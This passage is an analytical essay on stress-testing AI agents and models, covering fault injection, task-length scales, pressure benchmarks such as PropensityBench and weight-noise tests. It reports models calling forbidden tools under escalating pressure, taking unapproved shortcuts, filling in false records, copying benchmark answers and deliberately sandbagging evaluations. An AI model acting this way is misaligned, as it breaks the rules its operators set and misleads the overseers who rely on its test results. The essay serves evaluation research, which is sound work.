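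Setting a fault rate also doesn't guarantee that every agent encounters faults. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), faults reduced agents' average task-completion score by 60 percent, from 8.08 to 3.23. But no fault occurred in about 12 percent of the runs with faults switched on, in some cases because the agent gave a plausible answer without calling any tool. Excluding those runs, the score fell by 67 percent. An agent that skips its tools can therefore look robust because it was never under stress, so testers should report how many faults each agent encountered.

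### Ten models with clean and altered instructions

*AgentPerturb* covers more models, but at only one severity. It compares ten models on clean tasks and on versions with missing, irrelevant or wrong information. On APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, consulting and law, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the clean tasks. With altered information, Hunyuan scored 54.1 and Qwen 36.4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best clean score, 88.0, but came seventh with altered information, at 47.0.

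The set had only 25 tasks, so a clean score of 64 means 16 successes and could easily be off by 10 points. A model that was lucky on the clean tasks will also seem to lose more than it really did. Luck of that size can't explain DeepSeek's 41-point fall, but it could explain a good part of the 18-point gap between Hunyuan and Qwen.

### Has reliability kept pace with accuracy?

A research group at Princeton asked a broader question about agents. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models that companies had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. (They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.)

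They ran each task five times to see whether the result changed. They also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, made tool calls and logins fail with 20 percent probability, and changed the format of the tools' data. The robustness score for each kind of stress is the accuracy under that stress divided by the normal accuracy, capped at 1.

Most agents handled the faults well and the rewording less well. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for faults, while scores for rewording ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since a broken tool seems a more serious problem than a differently worded request. This may be because an error message signals that something has gone wrong, whereas an agent that misreads an instruction gets no such signal.

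Rewording also changes the ranking of some agents. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google lists Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on GAIA as 76.2 percent, while a competing agent scored 73.3 percent. Their rewording scores are 0.86 and 0.96, which imply accuracies of about 66 and 70 percent on the reworded questions. This reversal is suggestive, but with 165 questions, gaps of 3 to 5 points could be due to chance.

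Rabanser and colleagues used only one level of each stressor, so their results can't show whether performance falls faster as the stressor increases. An agent that scores 1.00 when a fifth of its calls fail might still collapse when two fifths do. The near-perfect fault scores are a good reason to raise the fault rate, as Ye and colleagues did.

Their most widely quoted finding is that reliability has improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy has risen steadily. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

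The way they define reliability makes this result less alarming. Their overall score averages robustness, consistency, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Robustness was already close to its maximum for many agents and couldn't rise much. Consistency depends partly on whether a task has the same result every time, which they calculate as

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always fails a task gets a perfect 1. If a better model succeeds in two attempts out of five, its consistency on that task falls to 0.04. On GAIA, the weakest agent answers 12.9 percent of the questions correctly and has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as the agent with the highest accuracy, 79.2 percent.

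Rabanser and colleagues chose this to measure reliability separately from ability, and the score does show whether an agent is predictable. But most customers would rather have an agent that sometimes succeeds than one that never does, at least if they can check its work. The share of tasks that an agent gets right every time would be more useful to them, and it can rise even while this consistency score falls.

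The Princeton group has also corrected some mistakes. An early version of the consistency formula gave zero to every task whose attempts didn't all end the same way. In GAIA, agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and many went directly to websites that hosted them. An agent that copies the answer will look robust to rewording whether or not it is. The group says it has closed these loopholes.

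### Making a puzzle bigger

Puzzles are an unusually clean stressor because a tester can make them larger without changing the rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for 7 disks and 1,023 for 10.

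Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, with standard versions of similar models. The standard models did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. A benchmark with only one puzzle size would have hidden how the comparison changes with size. The reasoning models also wrote less working as the puzzles approached the size at which their accuracy collapsed, even though they had room to write more.

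Critics replied that the test itself caused part of the collapse. Alex Lawsen pointed out that the models had to write out every move within a length limit. If a move takes ten tokens (the pieces of text models read and write), a 13-disk tower needs about 82,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. In another puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river under certain restrictions. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, so every model got zero on those versions however well it reasoned.

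These objections don't explain all the failures. Models were already failing on 10-disk towers, which fit easily within the limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated the experiment with only solvable river crossings and let the models work through the towers in stages. The models then solved crossings with more than 100 pairs but still had trouble with towers of about eight disks.

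Even a real collapse can come from a constant error rate per move, rather than from reasoning that fails at some size. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of getting each move wrong, whatever the size of the tower. It will solve 88 percent of 7-disk towers, 60 percent of 9-disk towers and 13 percent of 11-disk towers. H is about −0.09 when size is measured in disks, which looks like fragility, but it is positive when size is measured in moves, as in Ord's model of task length. The decline appears to accelerate because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

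Later systems have solved much larger towers. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues solved a 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They asked a small model for one move at a time and had several copies vote on each move. An agent that can run code can do this even more easily, because a program of a few lines can solve a tower of any size. The size at which a model fails therefore depends on how it is used, so a company should test the whole system it plans to use.

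### Task length as a measure of severity

The best-known severity scale for AI is METR's, which measures tasks by how long they would take a human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) puts the horizon of the best models then available, such as OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes.

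Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 22 times as long as the earlier 110 minutes.

A scale like this is useful because testers can extend it when models improve. An ordinary benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they all score near 100 percent, whereas METR can add longer tasks. METR had to do so, but by January 2026 even its expanded set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do (METR, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November, and they add in the rest of the title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

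But the time horizon isn't a scaled test in Taleb's sense. The long tasks are different from the short ones, as Zhao's criticism of failure rates showed, and they may be harder for reasons other than length. The November update has an example. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The need for judgment made these tasks harder in a way that their length doesn't measure.

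The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for AI barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

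This would distort H. Suppose a model succeeds on 80 percent of 3-minute tasks, 78 percent of 30-minute tasks and 40 percent of 5-hour tasks. With task length on a logarithmic scale, H is −0.18, which suggests that the model is fragile. But much of the bend may come from METR's tasks. If so, other models would show a similar bend on the same tasks. METR's fitted curves can't show whether the bend comes from the model or the tasks, because METR assumes an S-shaped curve that is symmetrical around the 50 percent horizon. On that curve, H is zero at the horizon for every model.

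The human times are uncertain too. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. METR's scale is therefore better for tracking progress than for deciding whether a particular model can be trusted with a ten-hour job.

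For that decision, a buyer could look at the 80 percent horizon, which METR also publishes. Two agents that both succeed half the time on ten-hour tasks might have 80 percent horizons of one hour and three hours. These horizons still wouldn't show how either agent's performance changes when the same task becomes harder.

### Do the results predict failures in use?

No study from 2026 appears to have tested agents at several severity levels and then checked which ones failed more often after deployment. The closest work shows that the stressors are realistic or argues that the results should apply to deployment.

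*AgentRobustBench* (2026) has the most direct connection to real use, because it traces each of its 22 kinds of disturbance to a published study or a problem developers had reported in widely used agent software. In one case, a popular framework set no time limit on requests, so an agent could wait forever for a reply. These sources are good evidence that such faults occur, but they don't show how often, or that an agent with a high score on the benchmark has fewer of them.

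*ToolRobustBench* (2026), which contains 15,456 altered tasks, found that success on clean tasks doesn't predict success under disturbance. The paper says this finding should also hold for live systems, but that its success rates shouldn't be expected to, because real services have login checks, usage limits and actions with lasting side effects that the simulated services lack.

In *AgentPerturb*, the ten models' robustness rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated. Kimi-K3 lost only 2.5 percent of its score on the professional tasks, the smallest loss of any model, but 28.1 percent on Toolathlon, a benchmark of everyday software. If robustness doesn't carry over between benchmarks, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to a company's own work. However, each benchmark had only 25 tasks, so noise alone could hide a moderate relationship.

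Engineers in other fields use severe tests to predict ordinary failures. In accelerated testing, they might run a component at a high temperature for weeks to estimate how long it will last at a normal one. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) suggest adapting this method to AI, with injected errors or altered inputs in place of heat. The method works when engineers know how a component's lifetime depends on temperature. Nobody has established a similar relationship between, say, the share of failed tool calls in a test and the number of mistakes an agent makes in a month of normal work.

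The main obstacle is a lack of data about use. Pan and colleagues point out that reports of AI incidents rarely include how much the system was used. Deleting the wrong file ten times is a terrible record for an agent over a thousand tasks, but a very good one over a billion. Without the number of tasks or tool calls, nobody can calculate a failure rate to compare with a test result.

A company that runs several agents could collect this data itself. It would measure each agent's ordinary score, its score at three or more severity levels and its H, and then record every task and every serious failure for some months. If, among agents with similar ordinary scores, those with steeper or more sharply bending curves failed more often, the scaled test would have been worth running. The company would need to give the agents similar work, because managers tend to assign the hardest jobs to the agent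 they trust most, which could make the best agent appear to fail most often.

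## Does rising pressure reveal unsafe behaviour that calm tests miss?

An agent under stress may fail to finish its work, or it may finish by breaking its instructions. A calm test can easily miss the second problem, because an agent that can do the job properly has little reason to break a rule. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) raised the pressure on agents in up to 12 steps to see when they would break the rules.

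### Twelve messages and a tool that never works

PropensityBench has 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and "self-proliferation", which includes an agent copying itself or resisting control. In each, the agent has a job, a safe tool for doing it and a forbidden tool that would also work. The instructions describe the harm the forbidden tool would cause. All the tools are simulated.

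The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the error is not its fault. At first the agent receives only the task and has 12 turns to write messages or call tools. If it gives up or uses all its turns, it receives a pressure message and another 12 turns. Sehwag and colleagues designed the 12 pressure messages to be increasingly forceful, and the agent can see the whole conversation throughout. The run ends when the agent calls the forbidden tool or has resisted all 12 messages.

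Each run uses one of six kinds of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, threats to the agent's survival, offers of power, shortages of resources, or weakening oversight. Each of the 979 scenarios has six versions, for a total of 5,874 tasks.

In one task, Gemini 2.0 Flash had to audit an encryption system, and its safe tool kept failing. A senior analyst wrote that the deadline was about seven weeks away and that unauthorised actions had a 60 percent chance of being detected. Later, a regional manager gave the model 96 hours and said the chance of detection was about 9 percent. The model wrote that the pressure was "immense" and used the forbidden tool.

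Sehwag and colleagues tested 12 models from 2025 or earlier. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which seven of them had used the forbidden tool by each stage. (The figures for messages 1, 2 and 6 are each model's final rate multiplied by the share of its failures that had happened by then.)

| | Calm | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 6 | Message 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
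| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 9.2 | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 30.9 | 51.1 | 75.6 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 14.2 | 16.0 | 29.8 | 46.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 16.7 | 22.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 58.2 | 69.0 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 70.8 | 75.2 |

Across all 12 models, the average rose from 18.6 percent in calm conditions to 46.9 percent after the last message.

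### A good calm result predicts little

Models that did badly in calm tests also did badly under pressure, but a good calm result predicted little. The four models that used the forbidden tool in more than 36 percent of calm tasks all had final rates above 66 percent. Five models had calm rates below 5 percent, and their final rates ranged from 10.5 to 77.8 percent.

Across the 12 models, the correlation between the failure rate in the calm test and the final failure rate is 0.68. This overstates how well the calm test predicts failure under pressure, because the final rate includes the calm failures. If we count only the tasks in which a model behaved well in the calm test, the correlation between its calm failure rate and the share of those tasks it later failed is about 0.39. With only 12 models, that could easily be chance.

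Asking the models would have been even less useful. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered "no" more than 99 percent of the time on average.

A better calm test might have caught some of this, though. Sehwag and colleagues also gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names while keeping the warnings about them. With these names, Claude Sonnet 4 used the forbidden tool in about 21 percent of tasks before any pressure, compared with 12.2 percent at full pressure, after 12 messages, when the names sounded dangerous. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figures were about 33 and 15.8 percent.

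Most of the curves rise steeply and then flatten. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, H is −35 percentage points with the calm stage, message 6 and message 12 as the three levels. Because the outcome is a harm, a negative H should be a good sign, yet this model worsened more than any other. H is misleading partly because most of that worsening happened before message 6. Also, each task can go wrong only once, so the most tempting tasks drop out early, much as the riskiest ones do in Zhao's analysis of long tasks.

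### Changing one condition at a time

In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the conditions separately. They ran about 39,000 episodes with seven open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8 Max. About 6,000 of these episodes were adapted from PropensityBench and used three simulated jobs, one each in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The safe tool either worked at once, worked after a wait and one retry, or never worked.

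Seven models each did three jobs, giving 21 comparisons between temporary and permanent failure of the safe tool, with 91 to 102 episodes per condition. The models used the forbidden tool more often under permanent failure in 18 comparisons and equally often in the other three. In the cybersecurity job, DeepSeek V4 Flash never used the forbidden tool in 102 episodes with temporary failure, but used it 42 times with permanent failure, always after it had seen the safe tool fail.

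The result is a little weaker if we count only cases where the model had seen the safe tool fail before using the forbidden one. The rate then rose in 14 comparisons and fell in three. All three decreases were in cybersecurity, where those models often used the forbidden tool without trying the safe one first. The tool list for that job described the forbidden tool as used under an authorised change request, which may have made it look acceptable.

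Pressure had no such consistent effect. Qi and colleagues applied one of eight kinds of pressure, at a low or a high level, by adding a passage to the starting instructions. When the safe tool never worked, high pressure raised use of the forbidden tool in 28 comparisons, lowered it in 43 and made no difference in 97. When the safe tool recovered, high pressure raised use of the forbidden tool in 22 comparisons, lowered it in 15 and made no difference in 131.

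Each of these comparisons had at most six episodes per side, so each is very weak evidence on its own. Together they cover up to about 1,000 episodes per side for each state of the safe tool, which should be enough to reveal a strong effect in one direction. But Qi and colleagues compared low pressure with high pressure, whereas some of PropensityBench's largest jumps came with the first, mildest message. If even mild pressure is enough to change a model's behaviour, this comparison would miss that change.

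The results were similarly mixed when models had to fill in records truthfully. Mentioning an incentive lowered the average rate of false records from 36.7 to 32.5 percent, while stating a preferred outcome raised the rate in 16 comparisons and lowered it in nine. Some of this variation is noise, because in 14 comparisons the two versions happened to show the model identical information, and the rate still rose in seven and fell in five. A reporting rule that implied a false figure had a much clearer effect, raising the average rate from 1.2 to 24.8 percent.

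*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reached a similar result with ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. It used seven realistic computer tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut. In one task, a team is short of cloud-computing credits, and the agent can take some from another team without the finance department's approval.

Blocking the official route raised the use of shortcuts from 4 to 37 runs out of 210, an increase of 15.7 percentage points. Telling the agent that success was critical made no difference, and adding an existential threat lowered the rate by half a point. Shortcut use varied widely between models. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of all the shortcuts in the study, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none.

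### What else rises with the pressure

These results suggest another explanation for PropensityBench's curves. An agent at message 8 is under more pressure than at message 2, but it has usually also seen the safe tool fail more often. The instructions say that some errors are temporary and worth retrying, so an agent may at first expect the tool to recover and gradually realise that it won't. This resembles the change from temporary to permanent failure that had a clear effect in Qi and colleagues' experiment.

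Pressure and the number of failures don't always rise together, because an agent can give up without retrying the safe tool and still get the next pressure message. But the number of failures in the conversation never falls. Even the calm stage has a broken safe tool, so PropensityBench never shows how the models behave when everything works.

The first message applies only mild pressure. It comes from an automated system or a junior colleague, and its deadline is more than six months away. In the financial version, the threatened fall in revenue is between 1 and 5 percent. Yet Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate jumped from 3.7 to 30.9 percent, which is a reason to doubt that pressure explains most of the increase.

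Each message also gives the agent another chance to break the rule. Suppose that pressure and repeated failure had no effect, and GPT-4o had a 4.7 percent chance of using the forbidden tool in every round. After the calm round and 12 more, its rate would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹³ ≈ 46.5 percent

which is almost exactly the 46.1 percent that Sehwag and colleagues observed. If some tasks are more tempting than others, repetition alone would produce less than this, by Jensen's inequality. Of the 12 models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash finished above the limit that this calculation gives, at 77.8 percent against about 39.

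GPT-4o's agreement with the formula is partly luck. Its rate after one message was 14.2 percent, and two calm rounds could produce at most 9.2 percent, so something about the first message, or about the failures before it, clearly affected the rate. But a final rate ten times the calm rate isn't by itself evidence that pressure had an effect.

The wording of the messages is a further complication because it hints at a solution as well as raising the stakes. Sehwag and colleagues used a language model to write the messages, and told it to encourage the agent to use the forbidden tool without naming it. In the oversight version, the messages also say that the agent is less and less likely to be caught.

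PropensityBench contains a small accidental test of whether the stakes matter. Near the end, messages 9 and 11 raise the stakes while the sender's rank stays the same, and messages 10 and 12 raise only the sender's rank. On average, message 11 set off 2.2 percent of a model's failures, compared with 1.3 percent for message 10 and 1.4 percent for message 12. Repeated failure of the safe tool wouldn't produce this rise at message 11, so higher stakes probably have some effect. But the rise is small, and only seven of the 12 models show it.

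### What a clean test would vary

A clean test would vary the pressure and the state of the safe tool separately. These rates of forbidden-tool use are invented:

| | Safe tool soon recovers | Safe tool never works |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 2% | 18% |
| High pressure | 3% | 40% |

A test that raises both together goes from 2 to 40 percent and seems to show that pressure adds 38 points. In fact, pressure alone adds 1 point, permanent failure alone adds 16, and the combination adds another 21:

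40 − 18 − 3 + 2 = 21

A developer could then prevent most of the harm by making the safe tool reliable, even if managers went on sending urgent messages.

No published study fills in this table well. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues fill three of the four cells: 1.9 percent with an open route and ordinary stakes, 1.9 percent with an open route and critical stakes, and 17.6 percent with a blocked route and ordinary stakes. They never combined critical stakes with a blocked route, so their finding that stakes don't matter comes from runs in which the agent could do the job properly, and nearly always did. Qi and colleagues combined pressure with a permanent failure, but ran very few episodes per comparison.

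A tester would need at least three levels of pressure for each state of the tool to draw a response curve. Each level should be tested in a new conversation, so that a model that breaks a rule under mild pressure still faces harsh pressure and the curve can fall as well as rise. The number of earlier failures and turns should be the same at every level. In some runs, neutral messages should replace the pressure messages. Sehwag and colleagues generated neutral messages for their scenarios but don't appear to report a comparison that uses them.

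The tester should also vary whether the agent has an acceptable way to stop, since real employees can usually tell someone that a job is stuck. In PropensityBench, an agent that gives up gets a more forceful message. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, an agent that faces a permanent failure and replies without calling a tool is asked to continue.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested this with the two Gemini models on the three tasks that had produced the most shortcuts. The models took a shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked, but in only 4 of 18 when they could also file an approved report that they were stuck. A reminder to report problems instead of breaking the rules worked equally well. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few runs, but both measures are easy enough to be worth trying.

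### How far the studies can be compared

None of this refutes PropensityBench. No model appears in both studies, and the newer models may respond to pressure differently. Qi and colleagues adapted only three jobs, whereas PropensityBench has 979 scenarios. They also applied pressure through a passage in the opening instructions, which is much weaker than PropensityBench's dozen messages from increasingly senior people, and they say they didn't calibrate its strength.

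The studies also measure different things. PropensityBench counts any call to the forbidden tool, while Qi and colleagues count only calls with valid inputs. Many of the shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* are much milder than the actions in PropensityBench, and a model that would borrow another team's credits might still refuse to help with a weapon. Comparing the rates directly is therefore unreliable. The effect of blocking the safe route is more convincing because, despite these differences, it appears in both studies that tested it directly.

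### Is extreme pressure realistic?

Only the milder pressures in PropensityBench are as realistic as Scale AI, the company that helped develop it, says they are. By the last message, a board member or founder may be writing to the agent about a job due within the hour, when 11 messages earlier the deadline was over six months away. In the financial version, the company's risk of default has by then passed 95 percent. Sehwag and colleagues left out their most extreme level, in which the catastrophe has already happened, to keep the scenarios believable.

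They also had 54 reviewers check the scenarios by answering ten questions about the workplace, the agent's role, the task, the tools and the consequences. A language model checked the pressure messages instead. An implausible message could change a model's behaviour by showing that the situation is a test.

A company can't use the failure rate under extreme pressure to predict how often its agent will misbehave. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn against reading even their own, more realistic results as estimates of risk in deployment. Accelerated testing would require a known relationship between how an agent behaves under threatening messages and how it behaves in ordinary use, and nobody has established one.

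The rate under extreme pressure can still be useful for comparing models. Gemini 2.0 Flash has a lower rate than o3-mini in calm tests, 3.7 percent against 15.6 percent, but a higher one at full pressure, 77.8 percent against 33.2 percent. If every case were either calm or extreme, Gemini would be the safer choice only while fewer than about 21 percent were extreme. A company that expects almost no extreme cases could reasonably ignore the full-pressure rates, unless a single misuse of the tool would be catastrophic.

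The early part of the curve is more useful to most buyers. Gemini 2.0 Flash had broken the rules in half of its tasks by message 2, when the deadline was still months away, so an evaluator can see that it is unsafe in this setting without simulating a bankruptcy. GPT-4o is harder to judge, because slightly more than half of its failures came after message 4. An evaluator who stopped there would report a failure rate of roughly 22 percent instead of 46, and would have to decide whether an agent in real use would ever face eight more rounds of the same demand with a tool that still didn't work.

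## What does adding noise to a model's weights reveal?

Threatening messages and failing tools change a model's task. A tester can also keep the task the same and damage the model itself by adding noise to its weights. Of all AI tests, this is the closest to shaking a cup harder and harder.

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. To add noise, the tester draws a random number for each weight, multiplies these numbers by a chosen amount, called the severity level, and adds each result to its weight. If the tester raises the severity level but keeps the same random numbers, the weights move in a straight line away from their original values, along what researchers call a random direction.

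### A flat stretch and then a cliff

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this method to test the safety of four small open-weight models: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. They raised the noise until it was half as large as the weights. At each noise level, they gave each model 80 harmful requests and counted an answer as unsafe if it contained no refusal phrase.

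Over a range of noise levels, all four models stayed about as safe as they were without noise. Beyond that range, which Peng and colleagues call a "safety basin", the rate of unsafe answers rose almost vertically.

The direction of the noise matters too. At one noise level, Llama 2 began writing a guide to creating viruses but still solved a simple arithmetic problem. With the same noise subtracted instead of added, it refused to write the guide and failed the arithmetic. The guide was useless, since it advised readers to start with the needs of the people they were trying to help, but it counted as unsafe because the model hadn't refused. A separate AI judge produced curves of a similar shape, so phrase-matching alone probably doesn't explain the cliff.

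Without noise, the models looked about equally safe, as they gave unsafe answers to between 0.2 and 2.5 percent of 520 requests. Peng and colleagues distinguish them with a score called VISAGE, which is 100 minus the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged over noise levels and random directions. Llama 3 scored 90.4, Llama 2 85.3 and Mistral 82.0. The paper gives Vicuna's score as 77.4 in one place and 73.3 in another.

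VISAGE's formula leaves out noise levels at which the model is completely unsafe. Taken literally, the formula could give a model that collapses at a noise level of 0.1 as high a score as one that lasts until 0.4. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest measuring the basin's width as well.

### How a small step misses the cliff

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, published scores at closely spaced noise levels, which are enough to calculate H. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-7B on a coding benchmark, with the noise in thousandths:

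| Noise | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

If a tester centres the test on a noise level of 3, a step of 1 gives H = (0.86 + 0.74)/2 − 0.80 = 0. A step of 2 gives −0.13, and a step of 3 gives −0.36. In the bank data, H on a smooth curve grew with the square of the step. Scaling up the result from a step of 1 in that way would still give zero here, so the smallest step does not reveal the collapse.

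H is exactly zero at the smallest step partly by luck. The benchmark has 164 problems, which gives H a standard error of up to about 0.04 at that step, and the scores come from a single random direction. But an error of that size would not turn zero into −0.36. On a maths benchmark, the same model's score didn't change up to a noise level of 1.5, so H is exactly zero for any test within that range.

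Past the cliff, H has the wrong sign, as it did for the cup that had already broken. It is about +0.23 when centred on a noise level of 6 with a step of 1. For a curve like this, it is more informative to raise the noise until the model fails and report that level. Qwen's coding score falls to about half its original value at a level of 5.

Peng and colleagues believed that only safety had a cliff, because the models' abilities declined gradually in their tests. Chen and colleagues also found cliffs in maths, coding and general knowledge. They attribute the disagreement to scoring. Peng and colleagues scored ability by the probabilities a model gives to answers, which change smoothly, whereas Chen and colleagues marked each written answer right or wrong. All-or-nothing marking can itself create a cliff, but Chen and colleagues reply that the model's wording often changed well before its answers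 became wrong, so the scores did not stay flat before the cliff merely because the model was repeating the same text.

Larger models seem to tolerate more noise. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the flat stretch was nearly twice as wide at 32 billion weights as at 7 billion. But all these models date from 2024 or earlier, and there doesn't seem to be a published safety test of this kind on a leading model from 2025 or 2026. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) still describes the same sharp edge and averages VISAGE over 100 random directions instead of Peng and colleagues' three.

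### When noise raises the score

Noise can also make a model do better. A model is sandbagging when it deliberately scores below its real ability, for instance because its developer wants it to look too weak to need regulating. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* that noise might break whatever was holding the score down before it broke the ability itself.

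Tice and colleagues tested eight models. Some were instructed to answer wrongly, and others were trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Mistral Large had neither, but it read a note in which a developer said the model would not be deployed if it did too well at maths. The researchers raised the noise in 100 small steps, repeated this with five sets of random numbers, and divided the best score by the score without noise. The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models that were not sandbagging, and between 1.18 and 10.3 for those that were.

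Some of the large ratios are less impressive than they look. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.3 on a multiple-choice science test could mean a rise from 9 to 93 percent, or from 2.5 to 26 percent. Guessing among four options would score about 25 percent, so the noise could have produced the second rise merely by stopping the model from choosing wrong answers on purpose.

The result for Mistral Large is much stronger, because guessing doesn't help with its maths problems. Two of the noisy versions solved all 30 problems, while the original model scored 66.6 percent. A model with a two-thirds chance of solving each problem would solve all 30 about once in 190,000 attempts, so luck is very unlikely to explain this, even over some 500 noisy versions. The written reasoning of those two versions also no longer mentioned the developer's note.

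H would hide this evidence of sandbagging, which is the rise in score as noise increases. If a score goes from 0.67 to 1.0 and then to 0, H is about −0.67, which suggests fragility.

### Why the signal is unreliable

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test at the UK AI Security Institute. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify which ones. That team classified only one model correctly at first, and two once it could train the models. The second team didn't use weight noise, so Taylor and colleagues tried it afterwards, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.

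The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it wasn't. The difference was statistically significant, but the two sets of ratios overlapped heavily. If both sets follow bell curves with the reported spreads, a sandbagged task would have a higher ratio than a non-sandbagged one only about 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Taylor and colleagues judged the method unreliable.

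They had seen ratios of about 2 in models that were only instructed to underperform, so sandbagging that comes from training may be harder to disrupt. That can't be the whole explanation, since Tice and colleagues' two password-trained models had ratios of 3.1 and 5. One of the institute's models had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers very closely, which may have made a difference, but two models are too few to tell.

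Adding noise can also improve models that are not sandbagging. Tice and colleagues assumed that it would almost never substantially improve such a model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that on some tasks most random changes to the weights raised the score, and that helpful changes were more common in larger models. The models that improved included OLMo 3 7B Base, for which they could rule out intentional sandbagging because its training data and methods are public. Some of the improvement was superficial. When they applied their method to a small Qwen model on a maths benchmark, 19.0 percentage points of correct answers came from fixing the format and 12.3 from solving problems it had previously got wrong.

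Their method tries thousands of random changes to the weights, keeps the best 50 or so versions and lets them vote on each answer. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains, then got similar ones without changing the weights by adding fixed random numbers to the scores from which the model picks each next word. This raised OLMo 3 7B Instruct's score on a maths benchmark from 63.3 to 81.3 percent, compared with 74.7 percent for weight noise. They attribute the gains to varied answers, selection of the best versions and voting. A higher score after adding noise is therefore weak evidence of anything hidden in the weights.

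Selection is a problem even without voting, because the best of 500 scores will usually be a lucky one. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tried 300 random changes on each of 18 models and kept the 20 that did best on a set of maths questions. On average, only a fifth of those 20 still beat the original model on new questions. A tester looking for sandbagging should therefore choose the best noisy version on one set of questions and score it on another.

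A large rise that survives this check is worth investigating, but finding no rise offers little reassurance. Taylor and colleagues had more success with training, where a single correct worked example restored both sandbagging models' full performance on the task it came from. This training sometimes improved the honest models too, so it is better for measuring what a model can do than for proving that the model was hiding an ability.

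### Does weight noise predict anything that happens in use?

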